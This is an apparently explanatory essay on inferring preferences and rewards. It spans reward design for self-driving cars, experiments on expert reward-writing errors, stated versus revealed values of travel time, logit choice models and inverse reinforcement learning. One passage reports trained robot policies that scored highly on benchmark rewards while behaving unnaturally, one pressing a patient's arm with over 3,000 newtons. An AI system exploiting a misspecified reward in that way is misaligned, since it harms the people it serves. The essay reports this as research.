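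The indifference point also helps people check numbers they cannot produce themselves. Suppose a holiday-booking program scores a tight connection at +40 if the traveller makes it and −360 if she misses it, compared with 0 for a safe connection. The indifference point is then a one-in-ten chance of missing the connection, and the program will book tight connections up to that risk. She may have no opinion about −360, but she can probably say whether missing one in ten is too often.

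### Numbers chosen to make training work

These functions may not reflect what their designers value. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and changed the weights or attributes until the car drove acceptably. A team may have set a crash penalty of 10 only because training went well with that number.

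Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low during training. A program that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and if each crash takes away half a million points, it may learn never to move. A small penalty lets it keep driving long enough to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can write down the true value of a crash first, start training with a smaller penalty and raise it as the car improves. Training can also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

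Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 functions contained *reward shaping*, meaning rewards for behaviour that usually helps rather than for the outcomes themselves. Some functions rewarded overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes makes training easier on a quiet road, but it also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 came from the closely examined papers, and none of those papers stated which part of the reward was the real goal and which was a training aid.

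The objection is largely right about what the survey can show. An engineer who wrote −10 for a crash might have given a sensible answer if asked what crash rate she would accept. The survey is strong evidence that published reward functions poorly describe what people want from a car, but much weaker evidence that their designers didn't know what they wanted.

### Experts who knew the goal

Even sincere designers can struggle to turn a clear wish into a formula. Knox and colleagues wanted an attribute for progress towards the destination and first tried the share of the route completed. That measure gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

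In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this difficulty by giving experts a goal and asking them to write the reward. They observed 30 people from four American research universities for an hour each. Most were doctoral students, and all had researched or used reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

A simulated creature lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if their creature did well.

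Giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a function that failed to express the goal. Most of the faulty functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

The main cause was that experts scored each situation separately and forgot that the rewards add up. About 83% of them reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink until time runs out, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating, even though the ranking looks reasonable because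 a hungry creature with water is better off than one without.

The same mistake could explain some of the driving functions. In the speed-based function in the table, the car earned one point per km/h of speed every tenth of a second and lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 km/h earns back those 100 points in less than two-tenths of a second, even though the penalty looks severe beside a single reward of 60.

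Trial and error did not reliably correct the experts' mistakes. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues also ranked 107 reward functions by how well the creature did under each of four algorithms. The rankings were mostly unrelated, so a good result with one algorithm did little to predict the result with another.

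This partly answers the objection. The experts failed even though they knew exactly what the creature was supposed to achieve, so people can choose bad numbers even when they are clear about their values. But because the experts knew the goal, the experiment cannot show whether people know how much safety they would trade for time. The experts were also trying to make training work, as the driving teams were, and the test was narrow, with only one grid and four numbers.

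A written reward can be useful evidence of what its designer wants, even if it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a machine interpret it using the situations the designer had in mind. If an engineer tested her function only on dry roads, the car can infer little from its omission of ice, and should be cautious on icy roads. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because so many of the experts' functions were right in some layouts and wrong in others.

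### Newer evidence, and rewards written by language models

People without training may be better at writing rewards than these results suggest, at least for simple tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed non-experts videos of a robot or a self-driving car. They asked for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour, and for a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end. In the main study, with 15 people and three tasks, 53% of the rewards and 82% of the goals were wrong. Many people's goals included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. With clearer videos and five new participants, the error rates fell to 33% for rewards and 27% for goals.

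The result was better than the researchers expected, and it is evidence against the idea that ordinary people cannot write rewards at all. But the tasks involved no chance and only six or seven facts each. The car had to collect a passenger, drop them off and keep its battery charged. Nobody had to decide how much risk a faster trip was worth, which is the kind of number missing from the driving functions.

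Engineers can now have a language model do the trial and error. The model reads a description of the task, writes several reward functions as computer code, and revises them based on how well a simulated robot performs when trained on each. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and notes that their rewards typically perform far better than ones written by people. Most of the generated rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights.

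The benchmarks that measure this performance rely on hand-written scoring rules, which have the same weaknesses as the driving functions. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected. Of 67 policies trained for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The naturalness ratings are weaker evidence than the force on the arm, because there were only two raters and they agreed less about what looked natural than about whether the robot had done the task.

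So the problem remains in these robot tasks, although language models now do much of the work. A model can search through weights far faster than an engineer, but the search needs a measure of success, which won't include a person's unstated wishes unless someone adds them. The study did not include driving. For driving, a language model could easily work out the crash value that corresponds to 500,000 km per crash, but someone would first have to choose the 500,000.

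Designers can also check a finished reward function against people's judgements of whole drives. Knox and colleagues' parked-car test does this with a single pair of outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences among many courses of behaviour. The measure can mislead a designer if the preferences people report are not the ones they hold.

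## How far do stated and revealed values differ when both are measured?

Economists have measured some trade-off rates twice, by asking people and by observing what they pay. The value of an hour of travel is among the best studied, and governments use it to decide which roads to build. On a toll road near Los Angeles, commuters paid almost twice as much for each hour saved as their survey answers implied. But for most other goods, people pay less than they say they would.

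### Asking and observing

The simplest survey method is an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay for a flight without a connection?" In a *choice experiment*, the respondent chooses repeatedly between described options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road, and an economist estimates the weights from those choices, usually with a form of logit model. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites a count of 727 articles in applied economics journals that used choice experiments in 2020.

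Economists estimate revealed values from tolls, fares and purchases, using much the same calculation as for stated values. But the features of real options often vary together. A toll tends to be highest when the free lanes are slowest, so an economist may be unable to tell whether drivers are responding to the price or to the delay. A survey designer can vary the two separately, and can also ask about a road that nobody has built yet.

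According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists long treated the gap between hypothetical and actual choices as a reason to reject stated preferences altogether. But the paper also cites more recent studies in which carefully designed surveys predicted actual choices or gave similar estimates.

### An hour on a Californian motorway

In *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, Small, Winston and Yan (2005) compared stated and revealed values on State Route 91 in greater Los Angeles. A ten-mile stretch of the road has four free lanes and two express lanes in each direction. The express toll changes by the hour on a preset schedule, and drivers must open an account and carry an electronic tag to use those lanes.

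For the revealed values, 522 people reported their actual trips in 1999 and 2000. About a quarter of them used the express lanes, which always took about eight minutes. Students timed repeated drives in the free lanes on eleven days so that the researchers could work out how much time each toll saved.

The stated values came from 81 commuters, who each considered up to eight imaginary trips. In one question, which Small and colleagues print in a supplement, commuters chose between a 25-minute trip on the free lanes and a 15-minute trip on the express lanes for $3.75. Unexpected delays of ten minutes or more would happen one day in five on the free lanes and one day in 20 on the express lanes. Ignoring the delays, a commuter who chose the express lanes would be paying $22.50 per hour saved.

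The value of an hour is a trade-off rate, so it comes from dividing two weights:

value of an hour = 60 × (weight of one minute ÷ weight of one dollar).

For households earning less than $60,000 a year, the weights fitted to actual choices were about −0.69 for a minute of a median-length commute and −1.87 for a dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives 37 cents a minute, or about $22 an hour. The weights fitted to survey answers were about −0.21 for a minute of a shorter commute and −1.00 for a dollar, which gives about $13 an hour. Across the whole sample, the median value of time was $21.46 an hour from actual choices and $11.92 from survey answers.

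The size of this gap is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval runs from $11.47 to $29.32 for the revealed median and from $7.09 to $21.06 for the stated one, so the two overlap. But the gap remained when the researchers changed their model to allow for the hour of travel, or for drivers' decisions to share a car or get a tag. The revealed median rose to between $23 and $28, while the stated one stayed between $10 and $12.

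Small and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how long they spend in traffic jams. Suppose a commuter pays $1.80 to avoid a delay that feels like ten minutes but lasts only five. An economist who times the delay calculates that she pays $21.60 an hour. When she answers a survey question about saving ten minutes, she pictures the same delay and is again willing to pay $1.80, which works out at $10.80 an hour. Her preference is the same in both cases, but the two figures differ because the economist uses the actual length of the delay and she uses the length she perceives.

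The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, although they cite separate evidence that drivers on this road overstate their delays. If it is right, the revealed value is the better guide to how many drivers will pay a given toll, but it is less clear that it is the better guide to what the commuter wants. If an accurate display told her she would save only five minutes, she might be willing to pay just 90 cents.

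The survey was better at identifying who would pay for the express lanes than how much they would pay. People who were more inclined to use the lanes in reality were also more inclined to choose them in the survey, and this correlation was strong.

### What riders pay to wait less

Commuters on a toll road choose when to travel, and those who travel at the busiest times may differ from the rest in ways economists can't see. In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by working with the ride-hailing company Lyft, which varied prices and waiting times at random. From more than 14 million observations, they estimated that riders valued an hour at about $19, roughly the median American wage after tax. The US Department of Transportation valued an hour of personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly income, or about $14 according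 to the public broadcaster WOSU (2020).

The average wait in the Lyft study was just over three minutes, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*. At $19 an hour, that wait is worth about a dollar. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people value a few minutes at the kerb, but weaker evidence of how a traveller would decide whether to spend an afternoon on a bus. Riders valued time 50% more in rush hour than at quieter times, and 20% more in city centres than in suburbs.

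*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies a taxi app in Prague that holds an auction for every ride. Nearby drivers each offer a price, the app adds how long each would take to arrive, and the passenger picks an offer or rejects them all. In most auctions a passenger could pay more to wait less, so each choice showed fairly directly how the passenger weighed time against money. The data cover 1.9 million requests by about 114,000 passengers between 2016 and 2018.

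Passengers valued an hour at $13.21 on average. When they had to choose between saving money and saving time, they took the cheapest offer two to three times as often as the quickest. The quarter of passengers who valued time most valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the quarter who valued it least, and lasting differences between people explained more of the variation than time of day or place did. A trip-planning program that used the average would therefore serve many travellers badly, even if the average were exactly right.

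A fare also reveals how much the person who pays it is willing to spend, and that person may not be the passenger. Buchholz and colleagues let price sensitivity differ between working hours and the rest of the day, partly because employers may reimburse daytime business trips.

### People usually state more than they pay

*Hypothetical bias* usually means that people say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real. Researchers typically measure it by asking one group what they would pay and having another group actually pay. They then divide the average stated amount by the average amount paid, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

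*Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 such comparisons from 87 studies. About half of the studies concerned private goods, which people buy for themselves, and the rest public goods such as environmental protection. In many of the comparisons, the researchers had used a technique to reduce hypothetical bias.

| | Comparisons | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
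|---|---|---|---|
| All | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| With a technique to reduce the bias | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Without one | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few comparisons produced very large ratios. The median hardly differed between private goods (1.41) and public ones (1.39). *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that Foster and Burrows's earlier analysis of 77 studies found almost the same median, 39% above the real value. Some researchers still quote a much larger bias. Xhakollari and colleagues, for example, repeat an estimate that people state about three times what they would really pay.

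One common technique is *cheap talk*, a short text before the questions that warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that such warnings reduced the bias. Individual experiments are less consistent. Xhakollari and colleagues looked closely at 12 studies that tested a warning and published its wording, and only three found it clearly effective. The low median in the table may therefore be partly due to other differences between studies that used a technique and those that did not.

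Researchers also disagree about whether choice experiments are less biased than direct questions. Penn and Hu found that they are, but Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), who pooled 77 studies of consumer goods, found that indirect methods of this kind overstated real values more than direct questions did.

The "real" payments in these comparisons do not always reflect how people behave in a market. Nearly half of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected took place in laboratories, and nearly half used only students. In environmental experiments, participants usually pay with money that the researchers have just given them. Someone given $20 for turning up may spend it more freely than her own wages, and the ratios would then understate the true gap.

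One reason for the bias may be that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so for free. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter argue for this explanation. In two experiments described in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021), they found significant bias when people chose how much to give to a wildlife campaign but none when people chose a voucher for themselves.

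This explanation does not fit every case. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (Aoki and Akai, 2022), people in Japan chose between mandarin oranges that differed in price and carbon emissions. Those who really bought an orange were willing to pay 0.53 yen per gram of carbon avoided, and those who made hypothetical choices in the same laboratory stated 0.52 yen. The bias was negligible, even though cutting emissions seems as virtuous as protecting wildlife. However, *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that equal averages don't show that every effect an experimenter measures would be the same with real money. A survey could correctly estimate the average amount people would pay for an orange and still be wrong about how much a new label would change it.

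### Why no single correction works

Dividing every survey value by 1.41, on the assumption that people always overstate, can make an estimate worse. The Californian commuters' survey value was $11.92 an hour, but their actual choices implied $21.46, about 1.8 times as much. Dividing by 1.41 would lower the survey value to about $8.45, further from the value their choices implied.

The gaps differ partly because they have different causes. A person who says she would give $50 to a wildlife fund may be overlooking how unpleasant it would be to part with the money. A commuter who says she would pay $1.80 to save ten minutes may be thinking of a delay that feels like ten minutes but really lasts five. Both errors can occur in the same survey, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which is larger.

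The gap also depends on which number the economist calculates. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. They concluded that many surveys overstate the total people would pay for something, or how often they would buy it at all, but get the trade-off rates between its attributes about right. A traveller might say she would pay up to €900 for a week in Lisbon when her real limit is €600, but be willing to pay €60 more to avoid a connection both in the survey and when she books. A program that helps her choose between trips mainly needs the €60 figure, while a hotel owner deciding how many rooms to build needs to know whether she will come.

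Transport is a partial exception to this pattern. Haghani and colleagues found that significant bias is widespread in transport experiments, although it is often negligible in health experiments. The value of an hour on the Californian road is itself a trade-off rate. Stated weights for travel time are therefore less reliable than the wider record of choice experiments suggests, unless there are some real choices to compare them with.

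### A price of risk from speed limits

Tolls and fares put a price on time, but they don't price the danger that drivers also weigh against it. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) used the states' decisions to work out how much saved travel time the states were willing to accept in exchange for one additional death.

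They estimated that the higher limit raised average speeds by about 2.5 miles per hour, or 4%, and the rate of fatal accidents by roughly 35%. Drivers in the states that raised the limit saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, plus or minus perhaps a third. A state that accepted this exchange must have valued the time at least as much as the life, so the figure is an upper bound on the value it placed on a life.

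This price is proportional to the value of an hour, so an error in valuing time produces the same percentage error in valuing risk. If the economists had used the $21.46 that commuters paid in California, the limit would have been about $2.7 million, and the survey's $11.92 would have given about $1.5 million. All of these figures are well below the $11.6 million that the Department of Transportation used in 2020, even after adjusting for inflation.

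The study reveals the preference of state governments. This represents residents' preferences only if the governments chose as residents would have, and residents who opposed the change faced the added danger anyway. Drivers decided separately how fast to go. The new limit allowed them to drive ten miles per hour faster, but their average speed rose by only a quarter of that, partly because many were already breaking the old limit. When choosing a speed, drivers may also ignore part of the danger to people in other cars, which a government ought to count.

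The calculation also assumes that the governments knew what would happen. If legislators had expected deaths to rise by 10% instead of 35%, they would have expected to save about 440,000 hours for each death, and their decision would fit any value of a life up to about $5.4 million. Most drivers have never considered trading lives for time, but they can consider it on a scale closer to their own trips. At the rate the states accepted, each hour saved came with a 1-in-125,000 chance that someone would die.

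## How can choices yield numbers that the chooser cannot give?

An economist can calculate from a traveller's choices how much she would pay to avoid a connection, without asking her. Consistent choices would give only a ranking of her options and some limits on her trade-off rates. The rest of the information comes from her inconsistency. She takes the direct flight less often as its extra cost rises, and the change in frequency shows how much the money matters to her.

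### What consistent purchases reveal

Samuelson's rule compares two choices at a time. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964) gives the conditions under which a single utility function could explain all the purchases in any finite list. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the question is trivial without some restriction, since a person who is indifferent between everything might buy anything. The usual restriction is that people prefer more to less.

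Suppose a traveller spends €100 on museum visits and boat trips in each of two cities. In the first city, a museum visit costs €10 and a boat trip €20, and she buys two museum visits and four boat trips. In the second city, the prices are reversed, and she buys four museum visits and two boat trips. In the first city, four museum visits and two boat trips would have cost €80, leaving €20 for more of either, so she must prefer what she bought. In the second city, two museum visits and four boat trips would also have cost €80, so by the same reasoning she must have the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both activities fits both purchases.

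A contradiction can also be a longer loop, such as preferring the first purchase to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. According to Afriat's theorem, if the list contains no such loop, some utility function fits every purchase on it. This function rises with more of each good, has no sudden jumps, and never shows increasing returns.

The theorem also provides a way to build the function. For each purchase t, a computer looks for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra euro at the time, such that for every other purchase s

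uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at the prices of t − cost of t at the prices of t).

Suppose the traveller had instead bought six museum visits and two boat trips in the first city, for €100, and two museum visits and three boat trips in the second, for €70. The second combination would have cost €80 in the first city, so she prefers the first. The first would have cost €140 in the second city, more than she spent there, so there is no contradiction. If an extra euro is worth one unit of utility in both cities, the formula allows the first combination to be worth anywhere from 20 to 70 units more than the second.

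Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies the same theorem to infer a radar's goal from how it responds to a drone. He recommends keeping every utility function that fits the radar's responses, because choosing just one would be arbitrary. As with Hicks and Allen's five positions, the utilities can be replaced with any other numbers in the same order without changing the choices they imply.

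Real shoppers often contradict themselves a little, and analysts can measure by how much. One measure is the share of her money that the traveller would have to be wasting for the contradiction to disappear, which is 20% in the first example. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that minimising the standard measures of inconsistency usually fails to produce a best-fitting utility function, but analysts can still work out which comparisons between options the data robustly support.

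Consistent choices can also show the range in which a trade-off rate lies. If a traveller always takes the direct flight when it costs $290 more than one with a connection, and never when it costs $310 more, avoiding the connection is worth between $290 and $310 to her. Few people, however, switch from always to never over such a narrow range.

### From frequencies to weights

Another traveller regularly chooses between a direct flight and one with a connection. She takes the direct flight 73% of the time when it costs $200 more, and 50% of the time when it costs $300 more. To turn these frequencies into weights, an economist needs a choice model, and the standard one is the *logit*. For two options A and B, it sets the probability of choosing A at

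P(A) = exp(U_A) ÷ [exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)].

The odds of A are P(A) ÷ P(B), and taking the natural logarithm of the odds leaves a simple rule:

ln[P(A) ÷ P(B)] = U_A − U_B.

So the *log-odds* of choosing A over B equal the difference in utility. Let c be the utility the traveller gains by avoiding a connection and p the utility she loses with each dollar. Her choices then give two equations:

c − 200p = ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1

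c − 300p = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 100p = 1, so p is 0.01 and c is 3. Avoiding a connection is therefore worth 3 ÷ 0.01 = $300 to her, although she never stated that figure or the values of p and c. If the direct flight costs $400 more, the difference in utility is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model predicts that she will take it 27% of the time.

The model has two unknowns, so it would have fitted almost any pair of frequencies. The 27% is the first number that her choices could show to be wrong. If she took the direct flight only 5% of the time at $400, either the logit would be wrong for her or a dollar would matter more to her at higher prices.

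In this example an economist could have read the $300 directly from the price difference at which she took the direct flight half the time. The logit is more useful when nobody has observed her choices at that price difference. If the direct flight had only ever cost $100 or $200 more, and she had taken it 88% of the time at $100 and 73% at $200, the same calculation would still give $300. That answer would depend more on the logit being right, because $300 is more than any price difference she had faced.

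Chance also affects the estimate. If she happened to take the direct flight 45% of the time at $300, the estimate would fall to about $283. Chance matters more for people who hardly respond to price, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Carson and a co-author (2019) show that the usual standard error of the ratio is undefined because the data never quite rule out a price weight of almost zero.

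### Scale

Doubling both of the traveller's weights, to 0.02 and 6, leaves the $300 unchanged because it is their ratio, but makes her choices respond more sharply to price. The table shows how often the logit predicts that she will take the direct flight.

| Extra cost of the direct flight | $100 | $200 | $300 | $400 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.005 and 1.5 | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
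| Weights of 0.01 and 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Weights of 0.02 and 6 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

This sharpness is called the *scale*. An economist can write it as a number μ that multiplies every utility in the logit, but choices reveal only the product of μ and each weight. A traveller with weights of 0.01 and 3 and a scale of 2 behaves exactly like one with weights of 0.02 and 6 and a scale of 1. Economists usually set μ to 1, so the estimated weights include the scale.

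For this reason, a larger weight does not by itself mean a stronger preference. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people whose choices depend heavily on things outside the model get smaller weights for everything inside it. On the Californian toll road, the weight of a dollar was almost twice as large in commuters' actual choices as in their survey answers. They may have cared less about money in the survey, or only answered less consistently. Dividing one weight by another removes the scale, so the value of an hour, which is such a ratio, was a fairer comparison.

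At a very high scale, the noise disappears. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the logit then predicts that a person always takes the better option. The traveller would take the direct flight every time at $299 and never at $301. An economist who had seen her choose only at $200 and $400 would know only that her value lay between those prices. A noisier traveller reveals more at those two prices, if the noise has the form the logit assumes.

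### Where the noise comes from

Economists usually interpret the logit through a *random utility* model, though it could simply describe frequencies. In this model, each option's utility is the sum of an average part, which depends on its attributes, and a random part. The person always takes the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. The logit follows if the random parts are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

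McFadden gives two interpretations of the random part. One person's tastes may vary from day to day, so that she dislikes connections more when she is tired. Or each person's tastes may be fixed but differ from other people's, and the randomness comes from not knowing who is choosing. Both interpretations lead to the same formula. If 100 travellers each chose once and 73 took the direct flight at $200, with an even split at $300, the economist would again calculate $300. But that figure would be the group's median, with half the travellers willing to pay more and half less.

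Rawat and Rust describe the noise as information that the chooser has and the observer lacks. The traveller may choose a flight because her sister lives near the airport where she would change planes. Her choice looks random to an economist who sees only prices and connections. Rawat and Rust show that the same formula applies to sequences of actions, which is how it enters inverse reinforcement learning.

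The unseen, random part of utility has a variance of π² ÷ (6μ²), where μ is the scale, according to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*. With μ set to 1, its standard deviation is about 1.28 units of utility. For the traveller who loses 0.01 units per dollar, that is equivalent to about $128 on the price of each flight. With weights of 0.02 and 6, it would be about $64.

Random choices can also contradict each other. Suppose someone picks Lisbon over Porto 80% of the time, Porto over Seville 80% of the time, and Seville over Lisbon 80% of the time. Any ranking of the three cities agrees with at most two of those preferences. If she always chose according to a ranking, even one that varied from day to day, the three percentages could add up to at most 200%, but they add up to 240%. McFadden describes a general version of this test, a counterpart for choice frequencies to Afriat's test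 for purchases, but notes that it becomes unmanageable with more than a few options.

### Options that are nearly the same

The logit's main weakness is that it gives too much probability to options that people see as similar. Its formula implies that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is available, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom in 1959 and derived the formula from it. McFadden credits the economist Gérard Debreu with pointing out the weakness in 1960.

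Suppose the traveller is at the price where she is evenly split between the direct flight and the one with a connection. A second airline then offers a connecting flight with the same price and times as the first, and she doesn't care which airline she uses. She would probably still take the direct flight half the time and split the other half between the two connecting flights. But the logit gives all three flights equal utility, so it predicts that she will take each a third of the time.

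The same mistake distorts the weights. If an economist sees her take the direct flight 50% of the time and each connecting flight 25% of the time, the log-odds of the direct flight over either connecting flight are ln 2, or about 0.69. With a price weight of 0.01, that raises the estimated value of avoiding a connection by $69, to $369, even though only the number of flights listed has changed and her preference is the same. Booking sites often list several nearly identical flights, so the error could be large in practice.

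*A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". It proposed a model in which the random parts of similar options can be correlated. When the traveller is tired, for example, both connecting flights become less attractive. Models of this kind are harder to compute, and in 1976 McFadden had judged one of them impractical for more than four options. The *nested logit* is a simpler repair. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* illustrates it with a red bus and a blue bus that are otherwise identical. The model groups the two buses and treats the choice of whether to take a bus separately from the choice of which bus to take. The analyst still has to decide which options to group.

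### People draw similar conclusions about one another

People also infer preferences from choices every day. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether they do so as the logit implies. In their first experiment, 85 students received 47 cards, each showing a set of options and the one somebody had chosen. For 43 students the options were bags of candy, and for the other 42, sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy, X, or could tolerate a particular shock.

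People gave the strongest evidence of liking candy X when they took a single piece of it instead of a bag of four other candies. Taking X and three other candies instead of one piece of a different candy revealed little, since nearly anyone would rather have four pieces than one.

Jern and colleagues compared the rankings with a logit run in reverse using *Bayes's rule*, which updates a belief according to how well each possibility explains what happened. In a simplified version, each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, and the observer starts with a 40% belief that candy X has a utility of 2. That belief rises to 51% if the chooser takes X over one other candy, and to 56% if the chooser takes X over two others, each offered separately. If every bag on offer contains X, the belief stays at 40%, because the choice reveals nothing about X.

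The full model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers had not fitted the model to the students' answers. A rival model used only the probability of the choice if X were the chooser's favourite. It did much worse, with a correlation of −0.51 for candy, mainly because it left out other explanations for the choice. For example, a person offered only one bag is certain to take it, whatever they like.

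These results support the general idea more than the logit. Replacing the logit with a model based on normally distributed noise lowered the correlation for candy only to 0.97. The evidence is also weaker for shocks, where students agreed less with one another. A rule that used one surface feature, such as the number of shocks the person had accepted, fitted 21 of the 39 students in the analysis better than the full model did, although the best feature differed between students.

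A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case in which an earlier theory could not determine which of two people liked a candy, X, more. One person chose X over two other single candies. The other chose a bag containing X and a second candy over two other bags of two candies. The second person gave up more candy, but may have wanted the other candy in the bag. The model implies that the first person probably likes X slightly more, and participants agreed on average.

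The third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared pairs of choosers. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and the other had made the same choice repeatedly. If people always took what they liked best, repetition would add no evidence. Participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as they should if choices are noisy.

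The choosers in these experiments were invented, so nobody could check whether the conclusions about them were correct. Morris and colleagues' observers watched real choices, so they provide a better measure of accuracy. They inferred people's weights fairly well for homes but poorly for films.

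## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a utility from driving?

A traveller who chooses a flight knows roughly what she will get, but a driver who pulls out to overtake chooses only her next action. Whether she chose well depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether an oncoming car appears before she is back in her lane. To infer the weights in her utility function from her actions, a machine needs a model of the road as well as a model of the driver, because it has to predict where each action was likely to lead. Most methods take the model of the road as given and estimate the weights.

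### The road as a decision process

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations s, such as a car's lane and its distance from the car ahead, and a set of actions a, such as steering into the left lane. For each situation and action, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next situation will be s′. The reward R(s, a) is the utility the driver gains by taking action a in situation s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward n steps ahead count γⁿ times as much as one now. With ten decisions a second and a γ of 0.99, a crash ten seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

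"Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action. The description of the present must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as a lorry that began to indicate a moment ago.

The value of an action combines its immediate reward with everything it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next situations and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. If the driver always acts for the best, V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′. Reinforcement learning starts with R and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works back from the driver's behaviour to R.

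### A thousand lorries

Suppose a driver catches up with a slow lorry on a country road. She loses a minute for each kilometre she stays behind it, and at the end of each kilometre there is a one-in-three chance that the lorry turns off. Ignoring discounting, if she stays behind it until it turns off, she loses m minutes on average, where m = 1 + (2/3)m, so m is 3. This figure comes from the model of the road, not from anything visible when she makes her decision.

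She could also wait for a long gap and overtake with care, or push through at once. Both options involve close passes, moments with little room to spare. She decides once for each lorry, and an observer records 1,000 decisions.

| | Minutes lost | Close passes | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 3 | 0 | 488 |
| Overtake with care | 1 | 1 | 488 |
| Push through | 0 | 3 | 24 |

Let t be the utility she loses with each minute and c the utility she loses with each close pass. In the logit, log-odds equal differences in utility, so

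ln(488 ÷ 488) = c − 2t = 0

ln(488 ÷ 24) = 2c − t ≈ 3.

The first equation gives c = 2t, and the second then gives t = 1 and c = 2. The driver gives up two minutes to avoid one close pass. This rate comes from the even split between staying behind and overtaking with care, while the rare cases of pushing through determine how large t and c are. If she had pushed through 30 times and chosen the other two options 485 times each, t and c would both be about 7% lower, but the rate would still be two minutes per close pass.

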